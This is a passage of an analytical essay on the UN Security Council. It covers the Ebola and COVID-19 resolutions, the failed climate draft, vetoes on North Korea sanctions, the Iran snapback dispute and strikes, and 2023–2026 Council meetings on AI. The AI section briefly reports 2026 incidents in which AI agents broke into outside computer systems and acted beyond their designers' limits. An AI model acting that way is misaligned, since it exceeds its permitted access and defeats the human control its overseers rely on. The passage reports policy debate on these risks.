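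The Council's earlier findings on weapons responded to alarming acts, such as arming an aggressive government or testing a bomb. Even when the Council called the human tragedy in Somalia a threat to the peace in 1992, it blamed a conflict, and armed factions were obstructing food aid. Nobody had intended the Ebola outbreak, and the people who fell ill had broken no rule. "Ebola was not the making of any of our countries," Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council. The Council's finding on Ebola shows that an Article 39 determination does not need an attacker or a weapon, which makes it the closest precedent for a danger that arises by accident, including one from AI.

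The Council's Ebola finding can be read broadly, as a precedent for treating any disease that spreads widely enough as a threat to the peace, or more narrowly, as a response to the violence that might follow if three fragile states collapsed. France stressed that some of the affected countries were just emerging from conflict, and Liberia still had UN peacekeepers. Colombia doubted that the crisis was strictly a security matter and wanted the General Assembly to decide which body should handle it. The wording of the finding favors the broad reading, but the Council's stated reasons favor the narrower one, which is safer to rely on.

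The Council encouraged, urged and called on governments to act, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or order anyone to do anything. It used "decides" only to keep the matter on its agenda. It had no one to coerce, since the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had themselves written on August 29 to ask for help. Although a finding of a threat often leads to an embargo that isolates a country, the Council called on states to lift border restrictions that were isolating the affected countries, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving them.

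Governments could ignore these requests, and some did. Australia's ambassador told the Council that blanket travel restrictions in the region were making it harder to fly in medical staff and supplies. Less than six weeks later Australia stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries, and Canada soon did much the same.

It is hard to say whether the resolution helped end the epidemic. The outbreak infected more than 28,000 people and killed over 11,000, far fewer than some early projections. But President Barack Obama had announced the largest American contribution, 3,000 troops, two days before the vote. The resolution probably brought in other help sooner, though nobody has measured by how much.

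### Weaker words for COVID-19

By July 1, 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 500,000 people worldwide, about two hundred times as many as Ebola had when the Council adopted Resolution 2177. The Council nevertheless used softer language in Resolution 2532, which it adopted unanimously that day. In the preamble, it considered that the "unprecedented extent" of the pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". The draft resolution (UN Security Council, 2020) contains the same words.

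The Council reused the Ebola resolution's phrase about extent but replaced its finding of a threat with "likely to endanger", the language of Articles 33 and 34 in Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. ESIL Reflections' *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* classifies the resolution as a Chapter VI recommendation, not a Chapter VII decision. The Council did "demand" an immediate ceasefire in all the conflicts on its agenda, but without an Article 39 determination or a reference to Chapter VII, a warring government had a good argument that it was free to refuse. The Council exempted from the ceasefire military operations against the Islamic State group, al-Qaida and other groups it had listed as terrorist.

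The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had appealed for a global ceasefire on March 23. The Council took a hundred days to support him, largely because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization, the UN's health agency. The International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, reports that one European official had not wanted the Council to "bite off more than it can chew" by commenting on matters outside security, though a ceasefire was plainly within its remit.

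Pobjie (2021) thinks the delay "vastly diminished" the resolution's impact but still considers the resolution highly significant. It is significant mostly as a sign of how broadly the Council now sees its role, because the demand had little visible effect on the fighting, and Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war less than three months later.

One likely reason the wording differed between 2014 and 2020 is that the Ebola finding concerned three small countries that had asked for help, while a finding on COVID-19 would have applied to the permanent members' own territory and raised awkward questions for China, where the pandemic began. The number of deaths had little to do with the difference.

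### The climate draft

The Council had acknowledged in a 2011 presidential statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats to the peace, and had since mentioned its effects in resolutions on Somalia, Mali and elsewhere. Ireland and Niger wanted a general resolution that would make such mentions routine. According to Security Council Report (2021), they removed a passage about appointing a special representative for climate risks while trying to win over China, India and Russia.

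The UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2021) described the effects of climate change as a "risk multiplier" and "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability", but proposed no Article 39 determination and no sanctions. It would have required the Secretary-General to report on the subject within two years and to account for climate risks in the UN's plans for preventing conflict. Peacekeepers would have received some training. The United Nations' press release, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, mistakenly gives the impression that the Council was acting under Chapter VII, which the draft does not cite.

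On December 13, 2021, twelve members voted in favor, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto. The record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021) gives their reasons.

Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate and security. He said this approach would distract the Council from the real causes of wars, and that peacekeepers with brief training could not judge the effects of climate. He also called it a "ticking time bomb", because climate change affects every country and anyone could use it as a pretext to put an unpopular government on the Council's agenda.

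India argued that the issue belonged to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which nearly all governments negotiate climate policy by consensus. India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, said that if the Council took it over, "a few States will have a free-hand", many of them the largest historical emitters. He accused rich countries of changing the subject from the climate finance they had promised and not delivered.

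China accepted that climate change could affect peace but said it was "far from clear" how it led to security risks. It complained that the draft left out the principle that rich countries bear more responsibility for climate change. It preferred to deal with the issue country by country, and it joined India and Russia in offering an alternative text on the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara.

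Russia's fear of a pretext was a weak legal reason for its vote, since it could have vetoed any later measure against itself or a friendly state. India had no veto, so it had better grounds to worry about what a general resolution might lead to. Nebenzia also counted the 80 countries that had not co-sponsored the draft as opponents, but one of them, Kenya, voted for it.

Kenya asked the draft's supporters what they hoped to achieve in the Council that they had not been willing to promise a month earlier at the climate conference in Glasgow, where some of them had backed weaker commitments.

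### Can the Council help with problems it cannot solve?

Critics call this widening of the Council's work "securitization", meaning that it recasts a social or technical problem as a matter of security. The Global Observatory, a website on UN affairs, described the Ebola resolution as securitizing health. The Council can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorize force, but these measures do not cure disease or cut emissions. Taking up such a problem can also move decisions from bodies where every government has a say to the Council, where five members have a veto.

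Supporters reply that the Council can deal with the conflict and leave the rest to other bodies. Norway told the Council that the aim of the climate draft was to prepare peace missions, "not to take on the task of other United Nations bodies". In the Ebola resolution, the Council had recognized the WHO's central role and urged states to follow its advice. The International Crisis Group agreed with China that the link between climate and war is complicated, but argued that this is why a forum bringing climate scientists together with experts on violence would be useful.

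The reply is a good answer to the charge that the Council was taking over, since neither the Ebola resolution nor the climate draft gave the Council any technical decisions, but it is weaker against the charge of futility. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, saw the draft's main purpose as symbolic and asked what the sponsors had gained from a predictable veto. The Secretary-General could have studied climate and conflict without a new resolution.

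Spijkers distinguishes threats to the peace from their root causes, and says the UN came to count disease and environmental harm among the root causes. The Ebola finding moved a disease from root cause to threat. The climate draft's sponsors did not attempt this for climate change, which they presented only as something that makes other dangers worse.

### Why three texts passed and one failed

The climate draft did not fail because it was too bold, or simply because it was too general. The Council had ordered a government to disarm in 2013 and had found in 2014 that Ebola threatened the peace, and the climate draft did neither. Other Council measures were also general, since the finding on chemical weapons applied to their use "anywhere" and the COVID-19 ceasefire was global.

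Each of the three resolutions that passed responded to a recent emergency with a fairly specific request, whether to destroy weapons, to send help and reopen borders, or to stop fighting. The Syrian government had agreed to give up its arsenal, and the West African governments had asked for help. None of the three required a permanent member to change its own behavior much, and in 2020 the Council agreed only after weakening the wording and exempting military operations that some permanent members wanted to continue.

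Climate change has no end date and no single place to send help. If the Council treated it as a threat to the peace, the obvious states to pressure would be the largest emitters, including China, the United States, Russia and India. Kenya made this point when it urged the Council to have "the moral courage to also deal with the major emitters". The draft resolution put no such pressure on any state, but the governments that opposed it were voting against what it might lead to.

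## Vetoes, disputed sanctions and strikes on Iran, 2022 to 2026

Five months after Russia vetoed the climate draft, it joined China in vetoing new sanctions on North Korea. All five permanent members had voted for every sanctions resolution on that country from 2006 to 2017. The five later divided even more deeply over Iran, and since September 2025 they have disagreed about whether UN sanctions on it exist. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, both times without the Council's authorization.

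### Two vetoes on North Korea

On March 24, 2022, North Korea launched an intercontinental missile, its first since 2017. The Council had decided in Resolution 2397 to restrict oil supplies further if North Korea tested such a missile again. The United States therefore proposed to cut the yearly cap on crude oil from 4 million barrels to 3 million, and the cap on refined oil from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. On May 26, thirteen members voted in favor, but China and Russia cast the first vetoes of sanctions on North Korea.

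The promise in Resolution 2397 was no more reliable than the Council's promise to punish chemical attacks in Syria, because permanent members are not obliged to vote as they once said they would.

China argued that more sanctions would hurt ordinary North Koreans and would not bring talks any closer. It also complained, fairly, that North Korea had received no sanctions relief after it stopped testing in 2018, although China and Russia had proposed some in 2019. But that complaint was as valid in 2021 as in 2022, and the timing of the veto suggests other reasons for it. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, and relations between China and the United States had been worsening for years.

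The second veto, on March 28, 2024, ended the panel of experts that had investigated sanctions violations since 2009. Thirteen members voted to renew it, Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to put an end date on the sanctions themselves. It also had a more direct interest in ending the panel, which was by then reporting on North Korea's supply of ammunition for Russia's war in Ukraine. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) notes that the panel's last report documented several Russian violations, and that Russia had stopped publishing its trade data in April 2022.

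The veto left the sanctions in place. They have no end date, so Russia would need a new resolution to repeal them, and the United States could veto it. The panel was easier to remove because its mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it. Security Council sanctions can remain in force after the members who agreed to them no longer agree, but a monitoring body that needs regular renewal depends on their continued agreement.

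### The replacement team

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to do the panel's work outside the UN. They are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. It found that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition from North Korea in 2024, and that North Korea had supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles and sent more than 11,000 soldiers. The arms transfers violated an embargo that Russia, a permanent member of the Council, had voted for. Russia had also delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil to North Korea, at least twice the yearly cap.

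In October 2025 the team reported that North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and about $1.6 billion more in the first nine months of 2025. Its September 2026 report covered North Koreans working abroad, whom other governments should have sent home by the end of 2019. These workers earned up to $800 million in 2025, according to a British government summary carried by Newsroom America. The Council's ban on such work seems to have failed almost completely, since the usual estimate of the workers' earnings before the ban was about $500 million a year.

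No veto can close the new team, and its members can publish intelligence that a UN body might never receive. But all eleven members are American allies or close partners, while the old panel included a Chinese and a Russian expert. A government that wants to ignore the team's findings can therefore dismiss them as one-sided more easily than it could the old panel's reports.

### How the Iran sanctions came back

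By the summer of 2025, little remained of the nuclear deal the Council had endorsed in Resolution 2231. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport 2025) reports that Iran held 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the Israeli attack of June 13. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 percent. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of 60 percent material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten.

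France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on August 28 that Iran was in "significant non-performance", which started the 30-day snapback period. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with the enriched uranium. On September 9 Iran signed an agreement in Cairo to resume the cooperation with the IAEA that it had suspended after the June attacks. The three European countries found the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites.

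South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required draft to continue sanctions relief. Mishra reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it on September 19. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of adoption, so it would have failed even without a veto.

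On September 26, China and Russia again proposed a draft, this time to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, to April 18, 2026. The fifteen members divided exactly as before. France's delegate said Iran had not met even a "minimal demand" to reveal where its enriched uranium was, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Sierra Leone wanted concrete steps with dates. The votes against the draft came from well beyond the Western group, which is relevant to Iran's claim that three European governments had hijacked the Council.

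The six old resolutions returned at midnight Greenwich time, when it was still the evening of September 27 in New York, so some accounts give the date as September 28. Three governments had said they believed Iran was in significant non-performance, and the sanctions returned automatically when the Council failed to vote for continued relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* incorrectly reported that the Council itself had determined that Iran was in significant non-performance.

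### Testing the two legal cases

The three European governments based their case for snapback on paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, which required a notification from a participant that "believes" there has been significant non-performance. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the Council that nothing else was needed. The three governments had never left the deal, so they did not have the problem that defeated the American attempt in 2020. Iran had also clearly breached the uranium limits.

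Russia, China and Iran replied that the notification was void, mainly because the Europeans had skipped the deal's slower dispute procedure, which runs from a joint commission to an advisory board. The three European governments had opened that procedure in 2020, but Sedehi writes that the commission never convened and the later steps never happened. He also points out that the Europeans had once made the same argument against Iran, saying it could not reduce its commitments before exhausting the procedure.

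This is the best argument on that side, and the deal's text partly supports it. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, which the Council annexed to its resolution, a complaining government is expected to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure, but a description of efforts is less than proof that every step took place. In the resolution itself, the Council only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures. It also said it intended to take into account "any opinion" of the advisory board, which allows for the board giving none. Paragraph 11 was the obvious place to make the earlier steps a condition, but the Council did not do so there.

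The second objection was that governments in breach of the deal could not enforce it. This had some factual basis, since the Europeans had kept nuclear and missile sanctions in October 2023 that the deal required them to lift, and Iran had seen little European trade after the American withdrawal. Russia, China and Iran quoted the principle in the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion that a party which disowns its own obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Sedehi notes that the Court has treated this "clean hands" idea cautiously and has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims on that basis at an early stage. He thinks reciprocity and good faith would be a better basis for the objection. However, snapback came from a Council decision under Article 41 as well as a bargain between the parties, and the Council did not make a complainant's own compliance a condition for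 using it.

Iran also said the Europeans had acted in bad faith. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that he had reached an understanding with France, which then broke down under American pressure. If that is true, the Europeans gave up a chance of a settlement, but it would not show that they were insincere in believing Iran had not met its commitments.

Finally, Russia says that Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, ending the old sanctions and the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. But the Council had decided in the same resolution that it would not expire if the earlier resolutions were already back in force. Whether it expired therefore depends on whether the August notification was valid.

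The Europeans have the better case on the text, though by a smaller margin than they claim. They relied on the least demanding reading of the procedure and had not completed its other half. No court has ruled on the dispute. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without any permanent member's consent, and an opinion would at least give smaller governments something to rely on.

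### A committee that cannot meet

Under Resolution 1737, a committee of all Council members oversees the Iran sanctions. It decides by consensus, so one objection stops it from naming a company, approving a report or even adopting an agenda. China and Russia, which say the committee does not exist, object to everything.

According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the restored committee held no meetings in its first eight months. It let through 13 requests for exceptions to the asset freeze, though each time China and Russia wrote that they did not recognize the committee. The UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, proposed eight people for a new panel of experts, but the committee appointed none of them. An American proposal to update the sanctions list also failed.

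The dispute then spread to committees unrelated to Iran. The Council distributes their chairs as a package each year, and members could not agree on one that included the Iran committee. By August 2026 the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to Massoud (2026) in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. The deadlock is also why the 1540 Committee had no chair at its briefing in March 2026.

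The Council could still hold a debate, because permanent members have no veto over procedure. On March 12, 2026, and again on June 9, Russia asked for a vote on whether to hold a meeting about the committee. Both times eleven members voted to go ahead, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The June meeting had no committee report to discuss because China and Russia had blocked it. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* summarizes the debate, in which members repeated their positions on snapback.

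Liberia made the most practical suggestion of the day, which was for the Secretary-General to set up temporary reporting by UN staff while the legal argument continued. Russia was unlikely to accept this because it already accuses the staff of taking sides by putting the old sanctions list back on the UN's website. It cites Article 100 of the Charter, which requires staff to be independent of governments. The accusation is a little unfair, since leaving the list off would also have meant taking a side.

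On September 10, FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) reported the IAEA board's first referral of Iran in twenty years. Twenty-three governments voted for it, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. China and Russia had supported a referral in 2006, and sanctions followed within the year. FDD, an American research institute that favors a hard line on Iran, did not expect either country to support sanctions this time.

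A week later the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the expert panel, which still had no members. Eleven members again voted in favor, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but because the vote was on a matter of substance, China and Russia were able to veto the draft (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). The American delegation accused the two countries of suppressing evidence about themselves. According to VOA, a broadcaster funded by the US government, the delegation had earlier alleged that Russia acquired Iranian missiles and sent Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the restored resolutions.

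The committee has no fixed term, so it continued after the panel ended. After the vote, the United States said it would concentrate on finding a chair and updating the list, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports. Both also need consensus. By October 1, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud (2026) in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. A body outside the Council, like the one for North Korea, would at least not be subject to a veto.

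For most governments, then, the sanctions are binding law that no UN body enforces. The European Union reimposed its own measures within days of snapback, while China and Russia said they would keep trading with Iran. A government on neither side can adopt whichever legal view suits its trade, with little risk of a UN investigation.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, hitting nuclear plants, missile sites, military commanders and scientists. On June 22 the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow (the once-secret site near Qom) and fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Esfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

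Israel told the Council that it had acted in self-defense against an existential danger. Its ambassador, Danny Danon, said that Iran could have produced enough material for several bombs within days, and asked how long his country should have waited. In its letter to the Council that month, Israel described the operation as part of an armed conflict already under way with Iran. In its letter of June 27, the United States claimed collective self-defense under Article 51 and said it had aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and remove the danger that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon.

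Danon's argument closely resembled the one Israel had made about Osirak in 1981, but the facts supported it better this time. Iran had a much larger and more advanced program than Iraq had then, and on June 12 the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. But although Iran had enough material for a bomb, the American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had testified in March that it was not building one, and the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. Iran would still have had to decide to build a weapon, make it work, and decide to use it.

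Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, wrote on the day of the attack that it was unlawful even under a broad view of imminence. He argued that a state may perhaps strike first when an enemy is committed to attacking and there will be no later chance to stop it, but that nobody had shown that Iran was committed to using a nuclear weapon against Israel.

The argument from an existing conflict avoids this problem. Iran had fired about 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 200 ballistic missiles that October, and both barrages were large enough to count as armed attacks. The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany suggested that the June operation could be seen as a new stage of that war. If so, Israel had to prove only that its operation was a necessary and proportionate response to attacks that had already happened and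 might resume, not that a nuclear attack was imminent.

That is the strongest defense of the strikes, but it has a serious gap. Eight months had passed since Iran's last salvo, and Israel had already retaliated for it. A state may use force in self-defense to stop an attack or prevent its repetition, but it cannot later use the same right against a different danger. Missile launchers had some connection with the attacks of 2024, but the centrifuges at Natanz had none. The American claim was weaker still, because collective self-defense depends on the victim's right. If Israel had no right to bomb Fordow, its request for help could not give the United States one.

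Other governments were divided. China, Russia and Pakistan condemned the attacks. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, affirmed on June 16 that Israel had a right to defend itself, but did not say that this right covered these strikes. President Emmanuel Macron of France shared the aim of preventing an Iranian bomb but said that the American strikes had no legal basis. In September Slovenia voted to let the sanctions return, but then told the Council that the attack on Iran's nuclear facilities was as unacceptable as Iran's disregard for its obligations.

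China, Russia and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire, but the Council never voted on it. The Council neither accepted nor rejected the self-defense claims.

### The war of 2026

The larger war began at the end of February 2026 with joint Israeli and American strikes, and Iran retaliated across the region. Israel and the United States again justified their attack as self-defense. At the March 12 meeting on the sanctions committee, the United States cited the disputed sanctions as a further justification for the war, according to a Reuters report in The News.

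It was harder to argue this time that the threat from Iran was imminent, because the June bombing had badly damaged its enrichment plants and the ceasefire between the three countries had lasted eight months. An argument that the 2025 war had never ended would let either side, including Iran, resume bombing whenever it judged that the danger had grown.

In Resolution 2817 of March 11, the Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan and called them a serious threat to international peace and security. Thirteen members voted in favor, and China and Russia abstained. Al-Jbori (2026) observes in *Is there a credibility gap at the heart of the UN Charter?* that the Council made no such finding about the strikes that had started the war.

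The Gulf states had not launched the attack on Iran, which was a reason to treat the two differently, but that would not explain the Council's silence about the attack itself. The simpler explanation is that the United States would have vetoed any criticism. Al-Jbori concludes from this and other wars that the Council's findings follow the interests of the permanent members more than the facts. He is right about Iran in 2026, but he overstates the point when he says that the Council never found a threat to the peace in Syria, since it did so over chemical weapons in 2013.

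In April Russia and China vetoed a draft that, according to The Jerusalem Post, seemed to open a way to legitimizing American military action against Iran. A two-week ceasefire began on April 7, and President Trump later extended it indefinitely. The United States and Iran reached a memorandum in June, but it collapsed within weeks. By late July the United States had reinstated a naval blockade of Iranian ports. The Council may authorize a blockade under Article 42 but had not authorized this one.

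### Force against a program on the Council's agenda

The Council had been dealing with Iran's nuclear program for almost nineteen years when the program was first bombed in June 2025. None of its resolutions authorized an attack, and it had adopted the sanctions under Article 41, which excludes armed force. The sanctions resolutions were not in effect at the time of the bombing. There was also no earlier authorization of force to revive, as Britain claimed to do in 2003 with the 1990 authorization against Iraq, and neither attacker relied on one.

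It is difficult to call the June 2025 strikes on Iran a last resort, because the most powerful peaceful measure available was still unused. France, Germany or the United Kingdom could have restored every Council sanction within thirty days, and neither Russia nor China could have vetoed it. American and Iranian negotiators were also due to meet on June 15, two days after Israel attacked. The Charter has no rule that lets threatened states use force because the Council cannot enforce its own decisions, although some people would say this leaves them no choice. Governments considered a rule of that kind in 1945 and left it out.

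The excuse is better for 2026, when the sanctions were back and Russia and China were obstructing their enforcement. But their obstruction justifies at most a complaint about those two governments, because vetoing a panel of experts does not make a nuclear program an armed attack.

The Council's silence does not make the strikes lawful either. In 1981 it could condemn the Osirak raid unanimously because the United States had taken no part in it and was willing to join the criticism. In 2025 and 2026 the United States was one of the attackers and had a veto, so the silence shows that a resolution condemning the strikes would have failed. The silence still poses some risk to the law, because future attackers will cite these strikes, and lawyers consider, among other things, whether governments objected when they assess whether a rule has changed.

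Within days, the bombing destroyed some of the buildings Iran used for work the Council had spent years ordering it to stop. But Davenport cites a French newspaper report that Israeli intelligence still thought Iran could restart enrichment, and Iran had probably moved its 60 percent uranium to tunnels at Esfahan too deep for the American strikes to destroy. Before June 13, IAEA inspectors visited the enrichment plants and measured that stockpile. Afterward Iran suspended its cooperation, and three months later France asked in the Council where some 450 kilograms of uranium had gone. In September 2026 Britain said Iran was still keeping inspectors out.

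Other governments with something to hide may conclude that letting inspectors into a site makes it easier to bomb. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built bombs, and by 2022 it could count on vetoes against new sanctions. Iran had no bomb and had inspectors at its main plants, although it had broken the limits it had agreed to. Israel and the United States attacked it twice in nine months. The Council's approach depends on governments letting inspectors in, and they will be less willing to do so if they think inspections make an attack easier.

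## Artificial intelligence before the Security Council, 2023 to 2026

Since July 2023 the Security Council has held at least five formal meetings that dealt with AI, but it has not ordered any government or company to act on the issue. On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, warned all fifteen Council members that humans could lose control of AI systems. China and Russia had vetoed the Iran expert panel days earlier.

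### From the first debate to the four-member statement

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first meeting on AI on July 18, 2023, when it held the presidency. According to the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern: powerful models were already widely available; AI tools, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents, could move around the world "while leaving very little trace"; and private companies had a leading role with few parallels in other strategic technologies. These are serious differences from the cases of Iraq and Iran, where inspectors could count physical material that a government held at known sites. Guterres nevertheless welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired partly by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

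Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the same meeting that governments could not leave AI development solely to companies. He asked them to invest in tests of what AI systems can do and how they fail, because no standards for such tests existed. Without such standards, he said, companies would always know more than the governments trying to hold them to account.

The Biden administration convened the second meeting on December 19, 2024. Two months earlier, the Council had adopted a Swiss-drafted presidential statement on science and technology. In it, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), members recognized that innovation could advance the UN's aims and committed to considering scientific advances more systematically. The statement was mostly optimistic and imposed no duties on states.

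By the third meeting, on September 24, 2025, the American position had changed. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* quotes the Trump administration's representative as rejecting "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also said that "ideological fixations", including "so-called 'existential risks'", endanger progress. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and AI pioneer, told the same session that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people.

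South Korea had convened this meeting as an open debate, in which states outside the Council may speak, and many speakers said little about the danger of building more capable AI systems. Russia's representative talked about lost jobs and a widening gap between rich and poor countries. Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing the technology. Poland's president thought the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict.

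Members also disagreed about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. According to Security Council Report, some members wanted the Council to keep up with technology so that it could prevent threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialized forums. Russia worried that the Council would preempt separate UN talks on autonomous weapons and on the security of information technology.

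On December 31, 2025, the last day of Slovenia's term on the Council, four members issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security. Slovenia initiated it, and Denmark, France and Greece supported it. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, reports that the four recalled the Council's "primary responsibility" for peace and pledged to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". They took no position on how to govern AI. The Council uses the phrase "remain seized" to keep a matter on its agenda, but four of its fifteen members cannot speak for it, and France was the only permanent member among the four.

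The Council discussed AI again on September 2, 2026, in an informal interactive dialogue, a private format in which it makes no decisions. Members talked about how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts, a much less divisive subject than whether AI itself is dangerous.

### France's case for the Council

France held the presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting for September 23, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Members had in mind several incidents that year in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems.

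Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, reproduces Barrot's explanation of why he called the meeting. Barrot wrote that the incidents showed AI models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and that they were then a very real threat. France judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

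At the meeting, France also argued that AI was making dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge that serves both peaceful and harmful purposes, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. On that reasoning, AI falls within the Council's purview, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

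The argument is fairly strong for biological and chemical weapons. In Resolution 1540 the Council affirmed that the proliferation of those weapons threatens international peace, and a model that taught an amateur to make a nerve agent would contribute to that proliferation. The Council has made no equivalent general finding to support the cyber part of the argument.

But the argument does not cover loss of control. An AI system that escapes its developer's control may do great damage without anyone learning anything from it. Barrot called the meeting mainly because of systems acting on their own, while his government based its case for the Council's involvement on people misusing them. This mismatch did not affect the meeting, because the Council can discuss a subject without settling its legal basis. France would need another justification if it later proposed a resolution on loss of control.

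Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said AI now needed international regulation, as the atom had then. He wanted governments to write common rules within the UN and strengthen oversight, so that the ability to understand and control AI would keep pace with its capabilities.

### What the scientist and the companies asked for

Bengio spoke this time as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a forty-member body that the General Assembly established in 2025. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him telling members that the Council "faces an unprecedented threat" and that the dangers are "real and imminent".

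Bengio used "threat" and "imminent" in their ordinary sense, not the legal one. A briefer who calls something a threat gives the Council a reason to consider a determination, but he has no vote and cannot make the determination himself.

According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Stanciuc reports that he also called for licensing of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. He grouped the dangers under catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

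Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build advanced systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, monitor them and align them with human intentions. He asked governments for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. He also wanted fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

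Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed cooperation in three areas:

1. Narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Methods of evaluation and verification, so that states could judge what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments.
3. Common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security.

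Amodei's first proposal is the easiest to agree on and would add the least. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 already requires every state to prohibit non-State actors from doing so. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it put duties on the companies whose models could help develop these weapons. Verification is harder and more valuable, because the other commitments mean little if nobody can check them. Council members also had the least to offer on verification, since no international inspectorate for AI exists.

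The executives were asking governments to impose restraint that their companies could partly adopt on their own. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," Bengio said in the chamber. "They can." The companies usually answer that a firm that slows down alone will be overtaken. This is a fair argument for common standards, but it does not excuse a company that releases a system it cannot control.

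Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, agreed about incident reporting and wanted companies to be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He was uneasy about the tone of the meeting, where Barrot had invoked HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he warned that science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions.

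None of the four is reported to have asked for sanctions or for a finding that AI threatens the peace. Governments could grant nearly everything the four requested through an ordinary agreement.

### What the other permanent members said

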